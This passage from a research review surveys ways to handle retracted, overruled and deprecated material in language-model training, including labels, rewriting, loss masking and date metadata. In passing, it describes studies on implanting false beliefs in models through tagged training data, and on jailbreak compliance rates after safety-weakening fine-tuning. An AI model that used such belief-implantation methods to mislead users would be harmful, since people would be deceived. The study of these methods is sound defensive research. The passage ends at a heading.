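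Krasheninnikov and colleagues have a partial explanation. Each training example pushes the model's parameters in some direction, which researchers call its *gradient*. They found that the gradient of a definition with the reliable tag was more similar to the gradients of the matching questions and answers. Training on such a definition therefore also makes the matching answers more likely. They don't know for certain why the gradients line up.

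The model didn't seem to retrieve the tag when it answered. When the tag came first, a probe of the model's internal activations couldn't recover which tag an alias had appeared with. This suggests that a model could give less weight to a retracted claim without being able to tell a user that a journal retracted it. Putting the tag between the alias and the name might help with both, because the probe could then recover the tag and the model also favoured reliable definitions.

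### Why the results differ

Both studies found that models absorb text marked as unreliable. Their results differ on whether the mark has any effect, most likely because only one group of models was given evidence that the mark predicted anything.

Stage 1 of the tag experiment included unreliable definitions for about 1,000 aliases, along with questions whose answers contradicted them, so the model could reduce its loss by learning to ignore those definitions. In the fine-tuning data used by Slocum and colleagues, only the English meaning of the warnings indicated that the claims after them were wrong.

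In a smaller experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues skipped stage 1 and used the ordinary words "is" and "is not" as tags. Even without supporting evidence, the model absorbed the "is" statements better when asked directly for a name, but not when asked about related facts such as the country where the person lived.

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) provide more evidence that models learn what a label means from examples. They wanted a label with the opposite effect, one that would make a model believe whatever the label contained. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about thousands of false claims. Before each document they put its claim inside a special tag, which they left out of the loss. They also included some true claims so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood.

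They then put new claims inside the tag in a prompt and counted how often the model acted on a claim without citing the tag as its source. The rate was 9% before training, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. The model was less convinced when users challenged it. These results suggest that many varied examples help a model apply a label to new cases, but the tag was in the prompt when the model answered, so they don't show that a label seen only in training would work. A developer could use tens of thousands of retracted papers as examples, though many of them aren't contradicted by any document in the corpus.

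Two other differences between the studies could matter. Each alias had one short definition, while each false claim had 40,000 documents supporting it. The aliases were meaningless, so the model had no prior reason to accept or reject their definitions. Slocum and colleagues' warnings worked only where the model already had strong reasons to reject the claim.

A more direct test could borrow a design from *Taken out of context* (2023). *Taken out of context* trained a model on conflicting claims from a reliable source and an unreliable source about what various chatbots do. Demonstrations for some of the chatbots confirmed the reliable source, and the model was then tested on chatbots without demonstrations. For court rulings, the conflicting claims would be the old and new rules, and the demonstrations would be questions answered under current law. If labels worked, the model would give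 the new rule for labelled cases without demonstrations.

### Source addresses as labels

Developers have already tried simple labels in pretraining. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. They call the method MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". For the first 90% of training, the model sees the domain, but the loss covers only the document. In the last 10%, the cooldown, the model trains on documents without domains.

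A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten standard tests. A normally trained model scored 55.7 with the same amount of data and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once because of the cost, but they found improvements at several model sizes and with three corpora.

The cooldown was essential. A model that saw domains throughout training scored only 50.3 when tested without them. Labelling every document risks the same problem, since most users won't put a label in their questions.

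Domains also changed the model's answers when they appeared in the prompt. On one test of common-sense questions, the model got 60.9% right with the domain of a trivia site in the prompt, 53.6% with that of the forum 4chan and 54.7% with no domain. The model did just as well on the ten standard tests when the researchers replaced every domain with a random string in training. Like the six-character tags, these strings had no meaning, so the benefit seems to come from grouping documents from the same source.

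But these tests measure general ability, not whether the model was less likely to treat a false claim from an unreliable site as true. A web domain also doesn't distinguish a retracted paper from a valid one in the same journal.

#### How detailed the label should be

*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of label on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Only detailed labels placed before the text sped up training. With full web addresses or detailed quality scores, the model needed 60 billion tokens to match a standard model trained on 100 billion. With detailed descriptions of topic and format, it needed 80 billion. A three-level quality score and a set of 576 combinations of topic and format made no noticeable difference. Combining two useful labels didn't improve the final result.

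A bare "repudiated" label is even less detailed than the three-level score, but it might still work. Fan and colleagues' result doesn't rule this out, because they measured how quickly the model improved at general tasks. In the tag experiment, just two labels affected which definitions the model absorbed. Still, a more detailed label gives the model more to learn from, and the detail is also necessary to describe partial repudiations accurately.

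*MAPLE* (2026) reports that keeping source information when pretraining on news articles gives a modest but consistent benefit beyond that of supplying it in the prompt. It suggests that the approach could work wherever several valid answers compete and a label can distinguish them. Overruled law fits that condition better than a fraudulent clinical trial does, because the old rule is still the correct answer to a question about the law in 1920, while the trial's result was never correct.

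Fan and colleagues note that the benefits of labels vary with the setting and prompt length, citing *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), which tested labels on artificial grammars. Prompt length could matter for repudiated claims, since users often ask about them in a single short sentence.

#### Which documents to label

A developer could label valid documents instead of repudiated ones. In an experiment in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), seven eighths of the training tokens came from useless, random biographies. Adding a special token to the useful documents let the model store much more of their content. According to the paper, labelling the useless ones would make less sense.

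However, the junk in that experiment was unrelated to the useful facts, whereas a repudiated claim directly conflicts with a valid one. Labelling documents as valid is also risky because the label encourages the model to rely on them, and journals will later retract some of them.

Labelling only the repudiated documents would be safer, because a user's question, which has no label, would then resemble the valid text more than the repudiated text. Slocum and colleagues' results show that this isn't enough by itself, since their models still treated the claims as true when the prompt contained no warning. The model would also need evidence that the label matters.

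### What a repudiation label should contain

A link to the notice helps the people who build the dataset, but a model can't follow it during training, so the label should include the important facts from the notice. The table shows what each label might contain for three familiar examples.

| | Wakefield paper | *Plessy*, just after *Brown* | `DataFrame.append` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Repudiated | Repudiated in part | Repudiated |
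| Scope | The whole paper | "Separate but equal" in public education | pandas 2.0.0 and later |
| Notice | *The Lancet*'s retraction, 2010 | *Brown v. Board of Education*, 1954 | Release notes for pandas 2.0.0 |
| Successor | None | Separate schools are inherently unequal | `concat()` |

The scope is the easiest part of the label to leave out, and its omission would do the most damage. If *Plessy* is labelled only "overruled", a model may learn that *Brown* decided more than it did. A label on the whole manual page for `read_csv()` would cast doubt on a function that still works. A model that learns to use the dates and version numbers can also give correct answers about the past. Abandoned moral views have no notices, so the developer would have to write the label and defend it.

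### Where the label should go

The label should come before the repudiated claim, because tags placed at the end worked poorly in the experiments by Krasheninnikov and colleagues. The best position may be between the name of the item and its claim, as in "The 1998 paper by Wakefield and colleagues, retracted in 2010, purported to link…". This follows the "alias, tag, name" order, in which the model favoured reliable definitions and the probe could also recover the tag. But the experiments used six-character tags, and the results may not carry over to full sentences. Inserting a label within a sentence also comes close to rewriting the document.

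A long document needs more than one label because developers cut long texts into sections for training, and a label placed only at the top would be missing from the later sections. Fan and colleagues used sections of 4,096 tokens and repeated the metadata on each one. At that length, a typical overruling opinion from the Supreme Court would need at least five labels. If only part of a document is repudiated, the label should appear next to that part.

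The label should also begin with a special token that ordinary text can't contain. Otherwise, a website could copy the format to make its own claims look valid or someone else's look repudiated. The developer can leave the label out of the loss, as Gao and colleagues did, because the model is meant to use the label rather than write it.

Adding labels from the start of pretraining may work better than adding them near the end. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, inserted short comments, based on a written set of values, into about 10% of pretraining documents. Models trained with the comments from the start made better choices in moral dilemmas than models that saw the same comments only in the final stage. The gap on one measure grew from about 4 percentage points in a smaller model to 19 in a larger one trained on more data. Late comments worked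 at least as well for resisting attempts to bypass safety training. These comments taught values rather than facts, and the model learned to write them, so the result may not apply to labels excluded from the loss.

If a developer uses a cooldown, repudiated documents shouldn't appear in it without their labels. Gao and colleagues could safely remove web-domain labels because most of the text was still worth learning from. But removing a retraction label at the very end of training would expose the model to the original claim without a warning. The developer could keep the labels on or leave those documents out of the cooldown.

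Labels must also cover copies and derivatives, which is the hardest part of filtering too. In the food supplement example, labelling only the original would leave most of the supporting passages unlabelled, and the model could not tell them from valid text.

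## Rewriting repudiated passages or leaving them out of the loss

Labeling a repudiated document doesn't change its sentences, so the model still learns to produce them. A developer can instead rewrite the passage to report the old claim and explain what is wrong with it, or keep the passage but leave its words out of the loss, so that the model reads them without learning to produce them. Researchers developed both methods for toxic or dangerous text, and the main studies didn't test either one on repudiated material.

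### Rewriting harmful text with context

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) changed the pretraining data to make models less willing to help with harmful requests. They first scored web pages for harm from 0 (safe) to 5. GPT-4o-mini scored a sample and gave a short reason for each score. Two cheaper models then scored the whole corpus, and the researchers kept the higher of the two scores because they would rather flag a safe page than miss a harmful one.

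Llama 3.1 8B rewrote the pages that scored 1 to 3. The researchers told it to put context before any sensitive idea, explain why the material was sensitive and make every sentence safe to read on its own. They used 12 prompts for different formats, such as podcasts and classroom lectures, and produced about 100 billion tokens. In one example, the caption of a postcard showing the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent tells a child about lynching and racism.

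Maini and colleagues combined rewriting with three other interventions. They turned the worst pages (those scored 4 or 5) into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. They turned those dialogues into articles, which they called moral education. Finally, they inserted a special tag at random points in harmful pages. When the finished model writes, a search procedure called SafeBeam drops the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the tag.

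They tested the interventions on models with 1.7 billion parameters. Each model received ordinary instruction training, which included some safety examples, and was then fine-tuned on maths problems, which tends to weaken safety training. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after this fine-tuning. Each row adds to the one above, except the second, which replaces the first.

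| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All web pages, unchanged | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% |
| Plus tags and SafeBeam | about 8% |

Filtering alone made the model slightly less safe than no filtering. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Adding the rewritten pages lowered the rate by 10.2 points, and adding refusals lowered it by another 8.5. Maini and colleagues credit moral education with the largest gain, but their figures show a drop of only 5.1 points. The order of the interventions also affects the size of each drop, since one added last has less left to fix.

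The model in the third row differs from the one in the first in two ways. It saw rewritten versions of the mildly harmful pages, and it never saw the worst pages. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the added context.

A follow-up paper, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), varied when the interventions began. With ordinary sampling, the safest base models were trained only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of pretraining, before the rewritten text was introduced. The least safe base models were trained only on safe text throughout.

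It is less clear whether rewriting preserves facts. In the original study, adding rewritten pages lowered the score on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, from 34.6% to 33.0%. In the follow-up, a model trained with the interventions from the start scored 12.7%, compared with 6.0% for the model trained only on safe text. Neither study tested whether the models had learned the particular facts in the rewritten pages.

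### What this would do to a retracted paper

Take the invented paper about a food supplement again, and suppose it contains this paragraph:

> We gave 40 adults the supplement for 12 weeks and 40 others a placebo. Recall scores rose by 18% in the first group and 2% in the second. The supplement therefore improves memory.

A harm classifier would probably give this paragraph a score of 0, because nothing in it looks dangerous. The developer would have to find it with a list of retracted papers, as in filtering, and give the rewriting model the retraction notice. If the notice says that the authors couldn't supply their raw data, a good rewrite might be:

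> A 2016 paper claimed that a food supplement improves memory. Its authors reported that recall scores rose by 18% in 40 adults who took it for 12 weeks and by 2% in 40 who took a placebo. The journal retracted the paper in 2019 because the authors couldn't supply their raw data, so these figures aren't good evidence that the supplement works.

The model still trains on nearly all the same facts, but no sentence now states the paper's claim as true. This is the main difference from placing a warning above the unchanged paragraph, which would still train the model on the unqualified sentence "The supplement therefore improves memory."

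Rewriting can also repair documents that a filter could only delete or leave unchanged. In the earlier example, 50 papers cited the supplement study without mentioning its retraction. A developer could correct the one sentence about the supplement in each and keep the rest. Developers can afford to do this at scale, since they already rewrite web text to improve its quality. *Recycling the Web* (2025) describes using a 70-billion-parameter model to rewrite every document in its starting pool.

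### What can go wrong in a rewrite

A rewriting model could easily write that the supplement doesn't improve memory, which the retraction doesn't show. Without the retraction notice, it would also have to guess why the journal retracted the paper. The models Thelwall tested usually gave the wrong reason, even when they identified a paper as retracted.

Models also change meanings when nobody asks them to. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three commercial models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, with feedback from a human expert. Even when the instructions allowed only grammar edits, the models changed the meaning significantly. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America wasn't ready for the cars. In its grammar edit, Claude Haiku reversed the claim to "the drawbacks do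 not outweigh the benefits" and removed the "perhaps". A similar error in a rewritten court opinion could turn a limited holding into a general one.

The scoring step also produces errors. During development, Llama 3.1 8B gave an article about motorised sunglasses a harm score of 4, based on supposed risks of self-harm and radiation exposure. Maini and colleagues chose other models for the final scoring, but those also tended to score safe pages too high. Each safe page wrongly flagged as harmful is rewritten unnecessarily.

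Even a careful rewrite loses the original wording. The Duluth caption gave the place and year, described three victims and said that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The excerpt of the rewritten conversation printed in the paper omits all these details and adds trees that the caption doesn't mention. The souvenirs would matter most to a historian, because they show how openly people accepted lynching. *Voice Under Revision* (2026), a study of personal narratives, warns that language models often leave no clear trace when they rewrite text, so a reader can't tell which features came from the original writer.

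The third risk is that one model's interpretation spreads through the whole corpus. If one model rewrote every opinion that relied on *Plessy*, it might attach the same account of what *Brown* decided to thousands of documents. A mistake in that account would be a consistent error, the kind that training didn't correct in Krestnikov's experiments. Having several models write the explanations might not help much if their interpretations are similar. Abdulhai and colleagues found that human revisions moved the essays in many directions, whereas different models' revisions moved them in much the same direction.

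A developer can limit the damage by rewriting less. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, split each document into pieces of 128 tokens, kept the earlier text as it was and rewrote only the next piece. They wanted the model to still see unsafe text and learn to follow it with something safe. They also trained the rewriting model to copy safe text exactly. In continued pretraining of a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the overall method improved safety by 18.5% and factuality by 36.2% relative to ordinary training. But the method also used another model to judge and reward the answers, so these gains can't be attributed to rewriting alone.

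For the supplement paper, this approach would keep the original paragraph and train the model to continue it with news of the retraction.

### Leaving words out of the loss

Selective loss also keeps the original as context, but doesn't require anyone to write a replacement. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, call their version SLUNG, short for "Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate". They give each token $x_t$ a flag $l_t$, which is 1 if the model shouldn't learn to write the token and 0 otherwise. The loss for a document is then

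$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[(1 - l_t)\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) + l_t\, f_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big]$$

where $x_{<t}$ means all the tokens before $x_t$. Unflagged tokens have the usual loss. For flagged tokens, the developer chooses the function $f_\theta$, and Wang and colleagues tested two choices:

- In the *masked* variant, $f_\theta = 0$. The model gets no reward or penalty for predicting the flagged token, but can still read it when predicting later ones.
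- In the *unlikelihood* variant, $f_\theta = \log(1 - p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}))$. The loss rises as the model gives the flagged token more probability, so training pushes that probability down.

*Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) masks the tokens that score highest for safety risk, leaving them out of the fine-tuning loss.

Here is how the two variants would treat a short passage that states an overruled holding and then its rejection.

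| Words in the passage | Flag | Masked variant | Unlikelihood variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 1896 the Court held that | 0 | Learns to write them | Learns to write them |
| separate but equal facilities are constitutional. | 1 | Only reads them | Learns to avoid them |
| In 1954 it rejected that doctrine in public education. | 0 | Learns to write them | Learns to write them |

Suppose the model gives "constitutional" a probability of 0.8. Ordinary training adds about 0.22 to the loss and pushes the probability higher. The masked variant adds nothing. The unlikelihood variant adds $-\log(0.2)$, or about 1.61, and pushes the probability lower. If the model gives "rejected" a probability of 0.1, that word adds about 2.3 in all three cases. The model can reduce the loss on "rejected" by using the flagged words that precede it, and so learn that a rejection tends to follow this holding.

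This only works when the correction comes after the claim. If the passage ended with "*Brown* rejected the doctrine that separate but equal facilities are constitutional" and the last six words were flagged, there would be no later text for the model to predict from them. Labels, however, seem to work best before the claim.

A retracted paper is harder still to handle, because the text after the claim is usually written as if the claim were true. If the supplement paper continues, "Older adults should therefore consider taking it", masking only the claim would still train the model to draw that conclusion from the claim. The developer would need to flag the conclusions too, or add the retraction notice to the end of the paper.

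### Measured effects

Wang and colleagues first tested the method on toxic language. They replaced about 5% of the last four billion tokens of OLMo 1B's pretraining with Reddit posts that had failed a toxicity filter. A classifier scored each sentence. The masked variant left both "possibly toxic" and "definitely toxic" sentences out of the loss, while the unlikelihood variant penalised only the "definitely toxic" ones.

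To measure understanding, they trained probes to recognise toxic comments from the model's internal activations. To measure generation, they scored the model's continuations of 2,000 prompts for toxicity. Both variants recognised toxic comments better than a model trained normally on the same posts, and wrote much less toxic text. The original OLMo, without the posts, wrote the least toxic text but was the worst at recognising toxicity. Adding only the harmless Reddit sentences didn't improve recognition. These patterns lasted through instruction training.

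The unlikelihood variant made the model worse at predicting harmless Reddit posts than the masked variant did, with a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 17.91 instead of 17.14. Using it on repudiated rulings might similarly make a model worse at writing in the style of a court opinion, even about good law.

A second experiment tested facts. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 1B on answers about invented authors and flagged only the authors' names. They then asked questions about the authors, with these results:

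| Training | Answers containing an invented author's name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary loss | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Masked | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Unlikelihood | 1.5% | 22.3% |

The untrained model produced so many names because it copied them from the questions. The two SLUNG models learned most of what ordinary training taught, though they gave about a quarter fewer fully correct answers. They avoided the names by writing "she" or "he", or by leaving out the subject.

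Masking doesn't always preserve understanding. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford used masking to stop models from learning medicine, and models trained on their filtered data scored around chance on medical exams. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' result if what a model learns depends on the text that remains unflagged. Wang and colleagues flagged the names and left the facts, while Rathi and Radford flagged medical text in general. A developer who masked every statement of an old doctrine might therefore produce a model that knows little about it.

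Masking also hides less than deletion does. Rathi and Radford compared masking flagged tokens with replacing each one with a blank marker. Restoring the medical knowledge by fine-tuning their largest model took roughly four times as much text after replacement as after masking. *Surprise Masking* (2026), a paper on protecting private data, notes that masked tokens remain visible as context, so a measured drop in risk isn't a formal guarantee.

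#### Flagging the input instead

The most worrying result for masking comes from Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*. They replaced about 10% of the words in a training corpus with plausible wrong ones, which made models worse at predicting clean text. Masking exactly those wrong words in the loss undid none of the damage in two families of small models, and made one of the families slightly worse. The models no longer learned to write the wrong words, but they still learned to use them when predicting the words that followed.

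Yuan and colleagues next kept the wrong words in the loss but marked each one as unreliable in the model's input. This undid about 40% of the damage, which suggests that a developer who masks repudiated claims should also mark them.

The comparison with repudiated text is loose, though. The wrong words didn't fit the sentences after them, whereas a retracted paper is usually coherent throughout. The experiment also measured how well models predicted ordinary text, and a model could do that well but still state a retracted claim as fact.

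### The model still has to state the old claim

A toxicity researcher wants a model that can recognise an insult but never writes one. The same result would be a failure for repudiated material. When a law student asks what *Plessy* held, the correct answer consists of the words that the example marked as not to be learned. A model that behaved like those that avoided authors' names might reply that the Court upheld a rule in 1896 and later rejected it in schools, without saying what the rule was.

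The flags in the example were arguably wrong, because "In 1896 the Court held that separate but equal facilities are constitutional" is a true sentence. A better policy might flag the claim where a document asserts it but not where a document reports it. It would then flag the doctrine in the 1896 opinion but not in *Brown*, so the model could learn the doctrine from the opinion that rejects it. But a classifier would have to tell assertion from report, sometimes within one sentence. Also, an obscure retracted paper may have no later document that reports its claim. For those papers, a rewrite that begins "the authors reported that" would be more useful to a historian than masking the claim.

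Developers can also let the model learn the old claim but teach it when to use it. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, a study of dangerous biology, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) put a special token before hazardous sentences and kept those sentences in the loss, leaving out only the token. In fine-tuning, the model learned to answer hazardous questions when the token was present and refuse them when it was absent. It then refused 33 of 166 ordinary virology questions, compared with 97 for a model that had learned only to refuse. In another test, models that retained more of the hazardous knowledge were better at refusing only the hazardous questions.

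A secret token may be unnecessary for repudiated claims, because the wording of a question often shows which answer the user wants. A user who asks "What did *Plessy* hold?" wants the old rule, while one who asks "May a state segregate its schools?" wants the current one. A developer could fine-tune a model on pairs like these to teach it to state the old rule for the first kind of question and apply the current rule for the second.

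## Dates, version numbers and deprecated code

"Could a state segregate its schools in 1920?" and "Can a state segregate its schools today?" have opposite answers. A model can get both right only if it has learned which rule applies in which period. Developers can make this easier by attaching *temporal metadata* (dates or version numbers) to the documents in the corpus.

### Putting the date before the text

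Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, proposed starting each training example with a short prefix such as "year: 2014". The model then learns to predict each token from the date $d$ as well as from the earlier tokens:

$$p_\theta(x_t \mid d, x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

The alternative is to train a separate model for each period. The date then determines which set of parameters, $\theta_d$, the system uses:

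$$p_{\theta_d}(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Dhingra and colleagues compared the two methods using T5, a Google model that fills in missing words. They further trained one copy on news articles from 2010 to 2018 without dates, another on the same articles with the year as a prefix, and nine more on a single year each. They then tested the models on missing names and dates in news articles, and on facts that change, such as which club Cristiano Ronaldo plays for. The scores, out of 100, measure how closely the answers matched the correct ones.

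| Training | News, 2010–18 | News, 2019–20 | Changing facts, 2010–18 | Changing facts, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dates | 30.6 | 27.8 | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| Nine yearly models | 33.4 | 26.7 | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| Year prefix | 32.1 | 29.5 | 29.6 | 22.2 |

The prefix improved every score by only 1.5 to 2.4 points. The yearly models were best on news from their own years but worst on later news, and together they had nine times as many parameters.

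The model trained without dates often gave the most newsworthy answer regardless of the year. Asked what position Theresa May held in 2014, it answered prime minister, while the model trained with date prefixes correctly answered home secretary. This is the same problem as the 80 documents outweighing the 20, and including the year partly solves it. On changing facts, the prefix didn't help a model with 110 million parameters, but it added 2.1 points for one with 11 billion.

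Date prefixes also made the model easier to update. When Dhingra and colleagues added articles from 2019, the undated model got worse on earlier years, while the dated one lost very little. With an even mix of old and new articles, the dated model needed a thirtieth of the training steps to match a model retrained on everything. If this carries over to law, a developer could teach a model about a new overruling without damaging its knowledge of the old rule.

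### Separate models for separate periods

Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *TiMoE*, developed the other method further. They trained six small models, called experts, on web text from six consecutive two-year periods between 2013 and 2024. When a question comes with a year, the system blocks every expert trained on later text and combines the predictions of the others:

$$p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}) = \sum_{k \le q} w_k\, p_k(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

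Here $q$ is the period of the question, $p_k$ is the prediction of the expert for period $k$, and the weights $w_k$ add up to 1. The weights can be equal, or a small network can learn to set them for each question.

The blocking guarantees that knowledge from 2020 can't affect an answer about 2016. On 10,063 questions whose answers change over time, the best versions beat ordinary models of about three billion parameters by roughly 3%, although each expert had only 480 million parameters. But each expert learned from less text, and on eight tests of general ability the best versions averaged 49.6%, compared with 52.5% for a single model trained on all the text.

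The method blocks newer experts, but for repudiated material it would be more useful to block older ones. It keeps later knowledge out of answers about the past, but every expert contributes to an answer about today. Suppose a court overruled a decision at the end of 2018. The three experts trained before then each give the new rule a probability of 0, and the three trained afterwards each give it 0.9. With equal weights, the combined probability is 0.45, so the system slightly favours the overruled rule. Learned weights could favour the newer experts. The developer could also use only the newest expert, but it was trained on just a tenth of the text.

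*DatedGPT* (2026) describes 12 models of 1.3 billion parameters, each trained from scratch with a different yearly cutoff from 2013 to 2024. Training each one took about 2,000 GPU-hours on A100s. A cutoff keeps later text out of a model's training data, but it doesn't separate valid from repudiated text written before that date.

### Choosing which date to attach

A document's publication date can differ from the period it describes. A history of segregation published in 2023 is dated 2023, but much of it describes the law from 1896 to 1954. Dhingra and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In their news articles, about 3.9% of sentences named a year between 2010 and 2018, and 2.1% named the year of publication. For the rest, the date prefix was only an approximate guide.

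Web pages are harder to date because developers often know only when a program collected them. Faro and colleagues sorted their text by this crawl date and warn that each two-year slice may contain much older material. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) report that only about 30–40% of the web addresses in the crawls they used had never appeared in an earlier crawl. The rest were return visits to pages that may or may not have changed. A 2015 tutorial that teaches `DataFrame.append` could therefore be dated 2025, wrongly suggesting that the method is current.

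### How models use a date in the prompt

Even models trained without date prefixes can use a year in a prompt. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) studied how four models with about eight billion parameters do this. The models complete "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" with "Real Madrid", and with "Juventus" when the year is 2020.

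The researchers gave a model a prompt containing a year, copied its internal numbers at the end of the person's name, and inserted them while the model processed the same prompt with a different year. The answer for the first year became more likely and the answer for the second less likely, while answers for other years hardly changed. So the model has begun to select the facts for that year by the end of the name. It also uses the year directly again just before it answers.

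This effect was mostly specific to the person. When Niwa and colleagues inserted the average change that the year made to other names, they reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. A model may therefore need to learn dated facts about a particular ruling or paper, because a general sense of "2010" won't supply them. The researchers studied only questions that the models already answered correctly, so the results don't show how often models succeed.

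#### The current year

Most users who want current law don't mention a year, so the model has to work out the current date. Developers often state it in the system prompt, but van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* that a model can repeat this date correctly while its grammar still reflects a different one.

One way to estimate what year a model treats as the present is to give it phrases such as "In 1960 there" and check whether the next verb is in the past tense. The implied current year is the first one for which the model rates "is" or "will" as more likely than "was". In 13 models that had only been pretrained, the implied year was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training data.

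They then told a one-billion-parameter model, which had been fine-tuned with the year in its system prompt, that the current year was each year from 1900 to 2250 in turn. When asked for the year, it gave the right one 94.6% of the time. The year implied by its verbs was right only 1.7% of the time and always fell between 2019 and 2030. Qwen3.5-27B did best among the newer models. It always stated the right year but implied it in only 53.3% of cases.

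The experiment tested verb tense rather than law or medicine, so it doesn't show which legal rule such a model would apply. But it does show that when a model correctly states the year, a developer can't conclude that the date affects everything else the model writes.

#### Answering as of a past date

A law student might ask how a lawyer in 1950 would have advised a school board. To answer, the model has to set aside *Brown*, even though the question doesn't mention it.

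Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tested whether three models could follow an instruction to act as if they knew nothing after a given date. Some questions were directly about a later event, and others were about something a later event had affected. They also tried prompting the models to restate the cutoff date and recall relevant facts with their years before answering.

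| Model | Direct questions | Indirect questions | Indirect questions with the recall prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.1% | 39.0% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 50.5% | 66.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.7% | 61.6% | 70.2% |

The models kept to the past date less often when the later event was only indirectly relevant, as in the student's question. The recall prompt helped, but asking GPT-4o to think step by step cut its score on indirect questions from 50.5% to 25.1%. Asai and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning brings up later events, which the model then uses.

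### Deprecated code

Code is a good test of temporal metadata because functions belong to numbered versions, and researchers can run a model's answer to see if it works.

#### Old code leads to old functions

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, collected 145 pairs of deprecated Python functions and their replacements. They found real code that called one or the other, cut it off just before the call, and asked seven models to write the next line. This gave them 28,125 prompts, 9,022 from outdated code and 19,103 from updated code. The models ranged from one with 350 million parameters to GPT-3.5.

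When a model called either the old function or its replacement, it chose the old one 70–90% of the time if the surrounding code was outdated and 9–18% of the time if it was updated. These figures cover a minority of the answers, because the models called neither function in 77–91% of cases. The models are also old, so current ones may have very different rates.

A model that predicts from context should complete old code with old functions. This may even be the right answer, since a programmer maintaining a project on an old version of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, needs functions that exist in that version. The problem comes when a programmer pastes in old code and wants to modernise it.

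Models also used deprecated functions more often in some libraries than in others. The rates were 40–100% for Transformers, where old and new functions appear in similar code, and under 20% for NumPy, where they don't. Similarity explains only part of the difference, because seaborn's rates were 20–60% even though its old and new functions appear in code as dissimilar as NumPy's.

Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the name of any deprecated function a model wrote, then letting the model finish the line. This fixed more than 85% of the deprecated calls in the open models, but it only works when the replacement is known.

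#### Naming the version

The obvious remedy is to tell the model which version the programmer is using. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its benchmark covers 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy.

In one task, models completed real code with a missing function call. Adding a description of the function, with its name removed, improved accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Also adding the exact version number didn't improve accuracy further. The description therefore helped by indicating what the programmer wanted to do, and gave no information about what had changed between versions.

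Cipollone and colleagues conclude that models are largely "version-oblivious". The completion task is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because more than four in five of its functions never changed, and for those the version number couldn't affect the answer. The models also rarely named a function from the wrong version, so a version number had few such errors to correct. When they were wrong, they tended to pick a common function that exists in most versions.

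Better evidence comes from a task that asked models to list a function's parameters for a stated version. About 6–14% of the parameters they gave belonged to a different version. A function that changes between versions resembles a partly repudiated ruling, because it survives with some of its details changed.

The table shows average scores across the tasks for functions that stayed the same and functions that changed.

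| Model | Unchanged functions | Changed functions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 11.3 |

The best models got most changed functions right, but none closed the gap. The gap was widest for the most recent library versions, and closeness to the models' training cutoffs didn't explain this. Letting three of the models reason for longer raised their scores, but the gap still widened from older to newer versions.

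The models in these tests had no tools, whereas a coding agent can read the manual or run its code. Cipollone and colleagues reply that an agent looks something up only when it is uncertain. A familiar old function that still runs gives no error message, so the agent has no reason to check.

#### Supplying the documentation

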